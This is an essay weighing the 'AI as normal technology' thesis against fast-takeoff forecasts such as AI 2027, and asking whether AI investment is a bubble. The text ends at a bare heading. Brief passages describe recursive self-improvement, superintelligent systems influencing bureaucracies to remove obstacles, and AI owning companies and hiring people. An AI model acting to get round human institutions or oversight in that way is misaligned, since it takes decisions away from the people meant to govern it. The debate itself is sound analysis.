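# AI as a normal technology, and whether hype is sustaining an AI investment bubble

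## The thesis, the investment boom and the terms of the dispute

In the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025 by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will matter a great deal, but that its effects on the economy will take decades to arrive because people, firms and institutions change slowly. Technology companies are putting hundreds of billions of dollars a year into chips and data centres for AI, much of it in the expectation of fast returns. People often confuse the dispute over how fast AI will spread with the dispute over whether those who finance it will get their money back.

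### The thesis and its rival

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the label, which has misled many readers, does not rule out upheaval or great wealth. Both are general-purpose technologies, meaning that most of the economy uses them, they keep improving, and they prompt further inventions. Narayanan and Kapoor reject treating AI as "akin to a separate species", outside the reach of ordinary institutions. They expect its diffusion through the economy to take decades, as electricity's did. Diffusion includes the changes in work and organisation that firms must make before they benefit.

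*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) describes a long chain of causes between a more capable model and any effect on society. Benefits and harms come when somebody deploys a system, and deployment faces limits outside the system. A hospital, for example, has to test a diagnostic tool on its own patients however capable the tool is. The argument therefore does not depend on slow technical progress.

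The opposing expectation is a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI within months or a few years. The mechanism usually proposed is recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human work. Each successor is a better researcher than the system that built it, so it produces the next generation sooner. The best-known account is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and co-authors published in 2025. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) write in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that many heads of AI companies expect something related, such as a century of progress within a few years.

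Recursive self-improvement (RSI) could happen without a fast takeoff if every round needed scarce chips or long experiments. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor rejected fast takeoff but left RSI open, writing that AI development would more likely be automated gradually than all at once. By November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues expected capabilities to keep improving quickly and planned to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research. They still thought the speed of AI's effects would depend on how fast people and organisations changed.

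The main disagreement is whether sufficiently capable AI could overcome the outside limits. Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Someone who expects a takeoff thinks superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases. A sceptic answers that clinical trials take years no matter who designs the drug. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptic's point but also ask whether trials could go faster, so their position allows for the bottlenecks to ease.

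Narayanan and Kapoor call the core of their thesis a "very weak claim", one that strikes many readers as almost a tautology. This is a weakness in how they state the thesis, because even someone who expects AI to remake the economy by 2030 could agree that its effects come through deployment. The claim that these effects will take decades is the part that people can test and that matters to an investor.

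### Who builds, who lends, who rents and who pays

Hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, do most of the building. They include Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta. Oracle and a number of specialist developers also build, and Nvidia and Broadcom supply chips. The owners rent out much of the computing power to AI developers, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and to ordinary businesses. *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports a Federal Reserve finding that, until 2026, strong cash flow limited the hyperscalers' need to borrow. That has changed, and *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026) points out that several builders now spend more cash than their businesses bring in.

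The lending often involves several parties. A hyperscaler with strong credit leases a data centre before it opens, and a developer with weak credit borrows against that lease to build it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* that the Federal Reserve found high-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders holding the riskier slices of the debt, while the largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, developers, utilities and related financing vehicles.

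The hyperscaler's promise does not appear on its balance sheet as debt. Such promises include leases that have not yet started, take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity, and residual value guarantees, under which the guarantor pays the difference if an asset ends up worth less than an agreed sum. The Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of these obligations at seven large firms. That figure is a maximum and does not discount payments due years from now, so it can't simply be added to the firms' debt.

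Each payment in the chain depends on another further along, and the last comes from those who use AI, such as subscribers, advertisers and firms that want their invoices processed. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the roughly $400 billion four companies planned to spend on AI in 2025 came to more than $250 for every iPhone user. "That's not going to happen," said the investor Paul Kedrosky. The comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because businesses will pay a good part of the bill and assets that last several years need not earn back their cost in one.

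Money can also circulate within the chain through circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that uses the money to buy the supplier's products. If a chip designer puts $10 billion into a model developer and the developer spends it all on the designer's chips, the designer books $10 billion of sales although no outside customer has paid either company. 樊 (2026) reports in *美联储重磅报告*, a Chinese summary of the Federal Reserve's report, that chip makers often guarantee the resale value of chips that smaller firms pledge as collateral for loans, and that chip designers and hyperscalers often own shares in the firms they support in this way. A fall in demand would then reduce both a chip designer's sales and the value of its shares in those firms, while also requiring it to pay out on the guarantee. None of this proves that the investment is unsound, since the supplier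 will have made a good investment if the model developer goes on to earn enough from outside customers.

### What "bubble" and "hype" mean

In everyday talk a bubble is any price that has gone up a lot. Economists mean something narrower, and Wang and Chen (2026), in *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?*, collect the main versions. A speculative bubble exists when prices stand above what the expected cash flows justify and stay there because buyers expect to sell at a higher price. In the usual notation the price of an asset at time *t* has two parts:

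P<sub>t</sub> = F<sub>t</sub> + B<sub>t</sub>

F is the fundamental value, the cash the asset is expected to produce, discounted for delay and risk. B is the bubble. Since B produces no cash, rational buyers will pay for it only if they expect someone to pay more for it later. In the simplest case, it therefore has to grow, on average, at the return investors require. If that return is 10% and a share's price includes $20 of bubble, the expected bubble a year from now must be $22. If buyers also see a one-in-five chance that the bubble bursts to nothing, it must reach $27.50 if it survives. A bubble that is more likely to burst has to grow faster while it lasts, which is one reason some statistical tests look for accelerating prices.

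Nobody can observe fundamental value, F, directly. Analysts estimate it from forecasts of revenue, costs and risk, so any claim that a price is a bubble depends on those forecasts. Wang and Chen conclude that when an AI share looks expensive, the market may have mispriced it, or the analyst's model may have left out some of the growth.

The alternative is a durable capital cycle, an investment boom that may overshoot but whose assets together earn enough to repay their cost. Individual builders can still go bankrupt during such a cycle, and share prices can halve.

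People also use "bubble" for three different troubles, which need not occur together:

- Overpriced shares are a matter of valuation, and the first losses fall on shareholders. Shares can be overpriced while every chip runs day and night, if investors had counted on even more.
- Overbuilt capacity means more data centres than customers will fill at prices that cover the cost. A rich company can overbuild out of its own cash without endangering a single lender.
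- Unsafe debt is debt that borrowers cannot repay if revenue disappoints. A busy data centre can default if its loan falls due before the rents have covered it.

The Federal Reserve also treats valuations and borrowing separately. According to 樊, it found that US share prices were high relative to earnings by historical standards, partly because of enthusiasm for AI. The ratio of prices to *expected* earnings had fallen over the year, but only because expectations had risen, so the fall is reassuring only if those expectations can be trusted. Wang and Chen further divide the question by layer, into chips, cloud services, data centres, models and applications. In May 2026 they concluded that the technological revolution was real but that there were bubbles in some parts of it, including highly valued private model developers and speculative data-centre projects.

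Hype means claims about what AI will do or earn that go beyond the evidence. High expectations alone are not hype. Narayanan and Kapoor use the example of the bar exam. GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, reportedly scored in the top 10% of test takers, which was evidence that it could recall legal knowledge but very little evidence that it could practise law. Predicting the end of the legal profession from that score was hype. Hype can feed a bubble, but each can exist without the other. Lenders may ignore a chief executive's boasts, and buyers may chase a rising price without believing anything false about the technology. Showing that hype *sustains* a bubble requires evidence of overpricing and separate evidence that inflated claims keep buyers investing.

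### Four combinations of speed and return

The speed of diffusion determines how soon users gain from AI. An investor's return also depends on how much of that gain sellers keep and how much the investor paid for the assets. Returns could therefore be high or low whether AI spreads quickly or slowly.

Even if AI spreads slowly and firms take twenty years to reorganise around it, investors can still do well. For that, builders need to add capacity only as paying customers appear, borrow for long terms, and put much of their money into assets that will still be useful when demand arrives, such as buildings and grid connections. Investors do badly if builders size their data centres for the demand they expect in three years, fill them with chips that age quickly, and take out loans due in five years, because the customers then arrive too late. People who read the normal technology thesis as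 a forecast of a bust have this second case in mind, and the thesis, if correct, does make it more likely wherever spending depends on fast returns.

Even if AI diffuses quickly, investors' returns depend on how much of its value sellers can keep. Investors do well if some sellers control something that everyone needs and few can supply. Wang and Chen see this among the leading chip companies, whose profits come partly from controlling a bottleneck. If rival products become close substitutes, customers switch to the cheapest, and the price falls towards the cost of running the machines, leaving little to repay the cost of building them. If AI saves its users $1 trillion a year, sellers take in $300 billion if they keep 30% of that but only $50 billion if they keep 5%, though AI is equally useful in both cases. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly observe that the price of a task tends to fall drastically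 once machines can do it. Railways and telecom networks ruined many of their investors even though they brought users lasting benefits.

Even a fast takeoff would not guarantee good returns, because a system that designs cheaper and better successors destroys the value of earlier models.

A market crash would therefore not prove the normal technology thesis, and the boom could still be a bubble even if adoption were rapid. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point in 2025, after the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. They warned that people who had moved towards their view because of the disappointment might not have understood it, since their claim is about what happens between capability and impact.

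### What each account predicts

The two accounts of the boom lead to different expectations about things that outsiders can at least partly observe.

| | Speculative bubble | Durable capital cycle |
|---|---|---|
| End-customer revenue | Stays far below what the assets must earn; much of the growth traces back to money from suppliers and investors | Catches up with the spending, and comes more and more from customers outside the chain |
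| Use of capacity | New data centres stand partly idle, or fill only at prices below full cost | Capacity fills soon after it opens, at prices that cover full cost |
| Debt | Borrowers need new loans to service old ones; guarantees grow faster than income | Borrowers repay out of operating cash, within the working life of the assets |
| Asset life | Chips lose their earning power before they have repaid their cost | Older chips go on earning, at lower rents, for as long as the builders planned |
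| Prices | Run ahead of expected cash flows, and collapse when new buyers stop coming | Follow changes in expected cash flows, including sharp falls on bad news about earnings |

Some rows distinguish the accounts better or earlier than others. Both accounts predict that revenue will be far below spending in the first years, because a data centre costs money long before it opens. Whether the gap is widening or narrowing is therefore more informative than its size. Heavy use proves little if the seller gives the service away or sells it at a loss. Share prices depend on F, which cannot be observed, so they are weak evidence unless the revenue and debt rows support the same account.

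The analyst Azeem Azhar has attempted such a test with a dashboard, which Fortune (2025) described in November 2025. Azhar tracks several gauges and counts how many are in the red: none or one means a boom, two mean caution, and three or more mean a bubble. At that point one was red, the gauge that compares the industry's revenue with its investment. Counting gives every gauge the same weight, which seems wrong here because a lasting revenue shortfall would eventually push the others into the red, while a credit market scare could pass without affecting revenue.

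The asset-life row is the one that connects the two disputes. If firms need decades to absorb AI, chips that earn revenue for only a few years have to recover their cost from early demand, while a building or a power line can still earn revenue from later customers.

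## The argument that AI will spread slowly, and the replies to it

The claim that firms will need decades to absorb AI comes from a four-stage theory in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology*. The first stage is the invention of methods, such as large language models. The second is innovation, which means building products out of those methods, and adoption and diffusion follow. Their guide of September 2025 splits diffusion in two: people learn to use a product, and then organisations, professions and laws change around it. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so a breakthrough in methods does little for the economy until the other three stages catch up.

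### Four stages and what slows them

Narayanan and Kapoor claim least about invention because their argument does not need it to be slow. But in 2025 they listed some factors that might slow it, such as the cost of hardware and AI researchers' tendency to crowd around popular ideas. They cited Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed over a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

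Innovation slows when a product has to learn from the real world and mistakes have serious consequences. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, surpassed every human at chess after only hours of playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data for the next version. That process took more than two decades because safety limited how much larger each round could be than the last.

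Nobody gets hurt in most office work, but much of the knowledge a developer would need is tacit, meaning that staff have never written it down. Developers have to collect it industry by industry, sometimes firm by firm, and many firms are unwilling or legally unable to share their data. Gaining new knowledge about people is even slower because it requires experiments on them. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will allow a rapid increase in such experiments, and don't think they should.

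Early adoption "happens at human speed", as Narayanan put it in slides for the World Bank. People have to change their habits and learn which outputs they can trust, and this takes longer where a mistake would be serious. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or pricing insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. One reason for the caution is that some tools have performed poorly in practice. Epic, a health-records company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

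Adaptation is the slowest stage, as it was when factories had to change their whole layout to benefit from electricity. It often requires many parties to agree, and sometimes they never do. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks are obvious. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a 2026 keynote to a machine-learning conference, Narayanan said that adaptation takes decades and had not really started even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early.

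Narayanan also explained why fast progress on part of a job need not speed up the whole. Software engineers decide what to build, write and debug the code, and then deliver it, which includes testing it, fitting it into customers' systems and answering for it. Writing and debugging was only about a third of the work to begin with. A standard formula gives the consequence. If AI speeds up a share *p* of a job by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

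1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If coding is a third of the job (*p* = 1/3) and AI makes it ten times as fast (*s* = 10), the whole job becomes about 1.4 times as fast. Even instant coding would raise that only to 1.5. Much of the dispute over slow diffusion is about whether *p* will stay small. If AI could also do most of the deciding and delivering, raising *p* to 95%, the same tenfold gain would make the whole job about seven times as fast.

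### A law firm, stage by stage

Law illustrates all four stages. According to a review of Narayanan and Kapoor's work, published in the online law journal Jotwell, the first stage is training a better language model and the second is building a legal research tool on top of it. The tool needs things the model lacks, such as access to current case law, a check against invented citations and a way to search a firm's confidential files without leaking them.

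Individual lawyers can take up AI quickly. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the doctor and writer Scott Alexander and others from the *AI 2027* team, cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. It also mentions the lawyers who had to admit that cases cited in their filings did not exist. Those lawyers had started using AI before they learned when to check its output.

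The firm has to change more than its lawyers do. If it bills by the hour, a tool that cuts ten hours of research to one will reduce its income until it finds another way to charge. It also has to decide how junior lawyers will learn when software does the work that used to train them. Other obstacles lie outside the firm, such as the bans on AI legal advice that Kapoor and colleagues criticise.

Even a profession that has fully adapted to AI might produce little more of what its clients want. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that in a field as competitive as law, productivity gains can feed an arms race. In his keynote, Narayanan gives the example that AI makes lawsuits easier to file, which creates more work for lawyers. Investors could still benefit, because a company that sells legal AI to both sides of every lawsuit could earn a good deal of money while society gains almost nothing.

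### Why high test scores say little about economic effect

Narayanan and Kapoor blame benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, for much of the hype about imminent economic change. They argue that benchmarks have poor construct validity, meaning they don't measure what people take them to measure. For example, sorting legal requests by area of law is easy to test because it has clear right answers. Automating the preparation of legal filings would change the profession far more, but that work is hard to test because it involves strategy on which good lawyers disagree. Narayanan and Kapoor think that, in general, the easier a task is to score, the less it resembles the work professionals are paid to do.

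Forecasts can have the same fault. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 95% chance that machines would reach "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040. The question defined parity by exam performance in mathematics, physics and computer science, so Narayanan and Kapoor think the forecast had little to do with whether AI would replace anyone at work. They prefer a different measure for each stage. Benchmarks suit methods, while uplift studies, which compare professionals working with and without the tool, suit products. Surveys can track early adoption, and adaptation should eventually show up in economic statistics.

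Their critics accept much of this. In a joint statement published in November 2025, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, both camps agreed that AI might beat human experts on all the main benchmarks of the day by 2027 or 2028. They also agreed that there is a gap between scores and usefulness, but disagreed about its size. Narayanan and Kapoor expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The *AI 2027* team thought that some tests of research engineering were important evidence of how close AI was to automating AI research. The construct-validity argument can't settle this disagreement, because it gives a reason to discount scores but no way to determine by how much.

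The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" is that general methods using more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that this had never been close to true in product development, and pointed to social media recommendation systems, which still needed about a million lines of hand-written code. That claim now looks wrong. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong in May 2026, replies that AI now writes much of this kind of code, including about 90% of the coding tool Claude Code. People still have to decide what the product should do, so the innovation stage hasn't vanished, but in software it has become much cheaper and faster than the 2025 essay suggested.

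### The case against "superintelligence"

People who expect a takeoff often picture intelligence as a ladder, with mice near the bottom, humans higher up and future AI far above. Narayanan and Kapoor call this picture incoherent for two reasons. First, intelligence has many dimensions, so there may be no single ladder. Second, what matters for society is power, the ability to change one's surroundings, and humans owe their power far more to tools and accumulated knowledge than to biology. Modern people are "superintelligent" next to their distant ancestors, although their brains are much the same. In this view, AI is another such tool, so the relevant contest is between AI working alone and people working with AI.

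"AI as Normal Technology" also argues that many tasks have an "irreducible error", caused by chance, that no amount of intelligence can remove. It says trained people are already near the limit at two such tasks, forecasting geopolitical events and persuading people to act against their own interest. It predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at either task.

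Alexander and the *AI 2027* team answered the first argument with a parody. By the same reasoning, they said, no machine could be "bigger" than a human, since size also has several dimensions, yet a jumbo jet plainly is. They agreed that some error is irreducible but saw no reason why the limit should sit at the human level. Forecasters improved a great deal after the 1980s, when the psychologist Philip Tetlock began to study who was good at forecasting. In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor replied that this improvement supported their own argument, because better tools raise human performance too. They don't think forecasting resembles chess, where computation alone gives a machine a decisive lead.

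*AI is not normal technology* has the better criticism. If "people with AI" is the unit of comparison, every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in people, so the claim is true by definition. A proper test is whether the human partner still adds anything. In chess, human-machine teams beat the best programs for some years, but by around 2013 the human added nothing. If that happened in law or drug design, having a human nominally on the team would be little comfort.

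The two predictions are at least testable. The LessWrong essay says they are "already being falsified", citing a Forecasting Research Institute projection that language models would match superforecasters by mid-2027 and a 2025 experiment in which GPT-4 usually out-argued human opponents. Neither refutes the predictions. Matching the best forecasters would remove any human lead, but it would not mean outperforming them. Narayanan and Kapoor specifically predicted that AI would fail to persuade people against their own interest, and a listener gives up nothing by being persuaded in a debate.

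### Cautious hospitals and impatient doctors

Alexander and the *AI 2027* team also disputed the evidence on early adoption. They wrote that Narayanan and Kapoor had looked at the most conservative users, whereas the most aggressive ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that bought a sepsis tool had to hold meetings, sign contracts and train staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT without any of that. In one study, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. After the chatbot Grok publicly praised Hitler in 2025, its owner briefly took it down, and millions of people kept asking it questions once it returned.

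Narayanan and Kapoor replied that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can make a model available to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many use it, for how long and for what. They cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, often to transcribe dictated notes, but only about 12% used it for help with diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% a year before. The 12% and 76% figures almost certainly measure different things. Both are compatible with a hospital where every doctor consults a chatbot but staffing, budget and waiting list have not changed.

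Another of their examples supports their argument less than they thought. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on a given day. Then GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically, and use rose dramatically. A change in the product caused the rise, as the stage model predicts, but a habit that had looked like a limit on how fast people change also disappeared with one release.

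### Whether capable AI could remove its own obstacles

The *AI 2027* team's main case requires only AI companies, parts of government and the military to adopt AI quickly, not hospitals or law firms. AI companies face little regulation and know the tools better than anyone, so the usual barriers hardly apply to them. If their systems then become superintelligent, the companies can use them to overcome the remaining obstacles, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted mostly by language models under human direction, describes a milder version in which very capable systems might adapt to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems.

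Narayanan and Kapoor answer by pointing to limits outside the AI, such as clinical trials, which Narayanan says often take 10 to 15 years and thousands of patients. That reply accounts for some of the delay but leaves open whether AI could shorten the rest. Suppose a drug takes twelve years, with seven spent waiting to see what happens to patients and five spent on design, recruitment and review. AI might remove most of the five. It can shorten the seven only if scientists find an earlier sign of success that regulators accept, or learn to simulate patients well enough to skip part of the trial. Kapoor and colleagues now want to investigate simulated testing, so they evidently don't regard the waiting time as fixed either.

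The self-driving example has a similar weakness. Alexander and the *AI 2027* team point out that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours at the wheel. If self-driving cars needed two decades, it was because the software learned far less from each hour than a person does, and future systems may not share that defect. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that there may be no single breakthrough that makes AI learn efficiently everywhere. Language models can already learn from a few examples in a prompt, but only for a limited set of tasks. Neither side can prove its case, because the dispute concerns methods nobody has invented.

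In their joint statement, the two camps defined their main disagreement more exactly. They described "strong AGI" as AI that learns, adapts and works on its own at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. They agreed that until it exists, AI behaves as a normal technology, because whenever AI takes over one part of a process, another part slows the whole process down. If companies built and deployed strong AGI within a decade, the normal technology thesis would have failed. Narayanan and Kapoor think this won't happen, because strong AGI could only be developed through long contact with the real world. The *AI 2027* team thought it more likely than not. As Sarma and colleagues observe, both sides expect existing AI to spread gradually, so today's adoption figures can't show which side is right.

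### Workers that can be copied

Factories had to be rewired before they could use electricity, but AI arrives over existing wires, and a firm that has one good AI worker can copy it a thousand times. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), who hosts a podcast on AI, calls slow diffusion "cope", an excuse for models that can't yet do the work. He argues that a truly human-like AI would be easier to take on than a new employee, because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and copying a proven AI worker would avoid the risk of a bad hire. Patel quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who says that skilled immigrants manage to join an economy immediately and that AI of human ability could do whatever they do.

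The comparison with immigrants leaves out licensing and liability. An immigrant surgeon often needs a local licence and can be sued, but AI has no settled equivalent of either. Still, most jobs require no licence, and for those the argument seems right.

But Patel uses it to reach a conclusion close to Narayanan and Kapoor's. He reasons that since firms do not treat today's models like eager new employees, the models must lack something. One biologist told Patel that her work included deciding whether a dot on a slide was a certain kind of cell or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said that anyone could train a model for that. Patel replied that no lab could practically build a training process for every such judgement, whereas a human assistant picks it up from a few remarks. This is also a problem of tacit knowledge, but Patel expects AI to overcome it within a decade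 or two by learning on the job.

The two diagnoses imply different paths for AI revenue, which matters to investors. Narayanan says that the economic potential of existing models "is already there", but that realizing it requires integration, reliability and new rules. If so, revenue could keep growing for years even if models stopped improving, and no single release would cause a jump. If Patel is right, revenue depends on an ability that models lack, so it could stall until a company supplies that ability and then rise sharply.

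theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, takes the generality of AI further. Earlier machines created new jobs as they destroyed old ones, but AI could do the new jobs too. The argument has three premises: some number of jobs exists, AI ends up doing any job it does better, and AI can do everything better. It follows that no jobs are left for people. The logic is sound, but the argument contains no dates. The second premise covers all of diffusion with the words "ends up", and how long that takes is the matter in dispute.

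### New firms in place of slow ones

If established firms take twenty years to reorganise around AI, competitors built around it from the start might take their customers. In the extreme case, AI would run the competitor. This is a stronger objection to the thesis than any claim about eager users, because AI could spread as new firms replace old ones, without any existing organisation having to change.

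In the keynote, Narayanan called a future in which AI owns companies and hires and fires people dystopian, whether or not the AI behaves well. Narayanan thinks governments should prevent this and can do so with hard work. As a forecast, this is weak because it makes slow diffusion depend on political success, presumably in every country with a large market. It also does not address the ordinary case of a small human team using a great many AI agents, which few people would want to ban.

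A better reply follows from the stage model. A new drug company still has to run trials, and a new firm can't offer legal advice through software alone where the law reserves it for licensed lawyers. Entrants are therefore likely to win first in fields where few licences are needed and errors do little harm, most obviously software. Narayanan speculates that firms could develop the software they use themselves, to the point where separate software companies may not be needed. That would be a large upheaval in one industry, but it would be weak evidence of how quickly AI will spread in hospitals.

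### What would count against the thesis

This claim looks almost like a tautology, which raises the question of whether anything could refute it. Narayanan and Kapoor decline to offer a scenario when people ask what 2035 or 2045 will look like, and they call such forecasting meaningful only within the rival worldview. Alexander and the *AI 2027* team complained that they could not get a timeline from the pair, and guessed 50 to 100 years based on an analogy in the 2025 essay.

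*AI is not normal technology* adds that slow adoption reflects how institutions work and doesn't make the technology itself normal. A change can take fifty years and still be unlike any before it. This is a fair point, but it mostly disputes the label, and someone deciding whether to finance a data centre needs to know how long adoption will take.

Parts of the thesis would be proved wrong if strong AGI were in use within a decade, a condition given in the joint statement, or if the predictions about forecasting and persuasion failed. Narayanan and Kapoor have also said that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong about all of it, and that this is more likely if AI developers achieve recursive self-improvement. The general picture of a long causal chain cannot be proved wrong, and they sometimes fall back on it to defend the claim that change will take decades. A practical test of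 that claim is whether whole industries reorganise around AI by the early 2030s, with new kinds of firm and new professional rules. If they did, the claim would be false even if nobody had built strong AGI.

### The objection that "normal" concedes too much

*Refusing "Normal Technology"* (Watters, 2026) criticises the normal-technology view from the opposite side. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* was about AI that does not work as its sellers advertise, yet a year later they called AI normal. Audrey Watters, a critic of education technology, asks what changed, and answers that AI still doesn't work as advertised and people may merely have got used to the deception. Calling a technology normal also suggests that its arrival was inevitable and counts as progress. Watters draws on the historian David Noble, who argued that corporate and military interests shaped automation in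 post-war America while engineers presented it as neutral. On this view, the question to ask about AI is who has the power to impose it.

Watters's criticism is partly mistaken. She takes "normal" to mean "mundane", a reading that Narayanan and Kapoor have repeatedly rejected, and they wrote in their book that only some AI was snake oil. Like Watters, they oppose the idea that technology determines its own course, and they stress how much choice people have over its use.

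The charge of inevitability is harder to dismiss. In the keynote, Narayanan said of economically transformative AI that "it might take a couple of decades, but we will definitely get there". In the stage model, resistance from unions, patients or voters chiefly slows diffusion. Kapoor and colleagues go further and criticise people who make preserving the status quo a goal in itself. Watters would say that a society may refuse a technology, a possibility the stage model leaves out. If enough people refused AI, some of the demand that investors are waiting for would never arrive.

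### From April 2025 to November 2026

Over nineteen months Narayanan and Kapoor kept the core of the argument and changed much of what surrounded it.

| Subject | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the pace | Human and organisational change | The same | Kept |
| Time needed | Decades | Decades in the keynote; no figure in the four theses of November | Kept, with less emphasis |
| Progress in methods | Possibly fast, with several possible brakes | Quick improvement expected to continue | Doubts dropped |
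| Nearness of RSI | "Nowhere close", in the September guide | Achievable in the lab, in the keynote; worth testing for often, in November | Earlier view dropped |
| Reach of the framework | Holds even if AI improves itself | Holds "unless and until" a discontinuity, for example through RSI | Narrowed |
| Institutions | Slow, which gives society time | A source of stability, but in need of serious reform | Broadened |

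The first change followed a year in which AI capabilities advanced faster than both camps had expected. In their joint statement of November 2025, they agreed that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. The LessWrong essay notes that by May 2026 an OpenAI model had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. Narayanan and Kapoor could reconcile this result with their view fairly easily.

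Their position on RSI changed more. In September 2025 they wrote that self-improvement would leave the external limits in place, and admitted only in a footnote that achieving it would make them more likely to be wrong. Less than a year later Narayanan stated that exception at the start of the keynote, though he still argued that RSI alone would neither produce superintelligence nor put everyone out of work. By November Kapoor and colleagues had made measuring progress towards RSI the first item of a research programme. One reason they gave was that AI was improving much faster on tasks whose results a machine can check than on open-ended ones.

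The new attitude to institutions has received less notice but may matter as much. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that many limits on AI are external "and should be". In 2026 Kapoor and colleagues wanted to loosen some of those limits, and criticised resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. If such reforms succeed, AI will spread faster because of changes proposed by people who accept the thesis. The original claim that AI's spread will take decades is therefore partly a forecast of how well governments and professions will change their own rules.

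## What electricity, railways and telecom networks showed

Narayanan and Kapoor's estimate of "decades" relies heavily on one precedent, the electrification of factories. People who expect an AI crash usually cite Britain's railway mania of the 1840s and the telecom boom of the late 1990s. These few cases are not a random sample. Electricity, railways and the internet are famous because they succeeded, while nuclear power, which promoters once expected to be too cheap to meter, is rarely cited. The usual precedents are therefore a poor guide to how often a promising technology disappoints.

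Choosing cases because they had bubbles distorts the sample too. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) cites a book by Brent Goldfarb and David Kirsch, who found that some new technologies spread without a bubble. The cases also overlap. In *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, David and Wright (1999) noticed that economists' lists of general-purpose technologies ranged from the waterwheel to lasers, and doubted that history had been long enough for so many separate revolutions. The computer, the internet and the fibre network are arguably one case counted three times. Researchers have much larger samples for estimating how often share prices crash after steep rises, but the history of whole technologies can show only what may happen and why, not how likely it is.

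### The electric factory

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how, before electricity, one steam engine or water wheel drove an entire factory. It turned iron shafts that ran along the ceilings, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The whole network turned all day even if only one machine was in use, and a single broken shaft could stop all the machines in a room. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, even when another layout would have suited the work better.

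Factories probably first used electricity to drive machinery in 1883. Early adopters kept the shafts and belts and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. This saved some fuel and let a mill draw power from a distant river, but it didn't change how people worked. Owners later split their machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. The big gains came when they put a motor on every machine. Without overhead shafts, a factory could be a light, single-storey building with machines arranged in the order of the work, and staff could alter one department without stopping the others.

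The economic historian Paul David made this story famous in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. According to David (2000), *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, electric motors supplied less than 0.5% of American factory power at the end of the 1880s, about 5% in 1899 and 11% in 1904. Horsepower figures from Atack and Bateman, in *Power in manufacturing*, imply a share of about 25% in 1909 and 55% in 1919. By 1929, according to Devine, the share was 78%.

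Factory owners had good reasons to delay electrification. David and Wright point out that the old steam-driven plants still worked, so replacing them did not pay until a firm wanted a new building anyway. Power from central stations also became much cheaper only from about 1914 to 1917, as utilities built large plants and regional networks. Productivity then rose suddenly. For three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1 percentage point a year faster than the labour and capital it used. Between 1919 and 1929 the gap was more than 5 percentage points a year, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 industry groups.

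Higher wages also gave American employers a reason to reorganise. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade before. In some other industrial countries, however, electrification brought no lasting rise in productivity growth. The American case is good evidence that reorganising can take longer than inventing, but the figure of forty years should not be applied to AI, because electrification required power stations and new buildings.

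### Computers and the productivity J-curve

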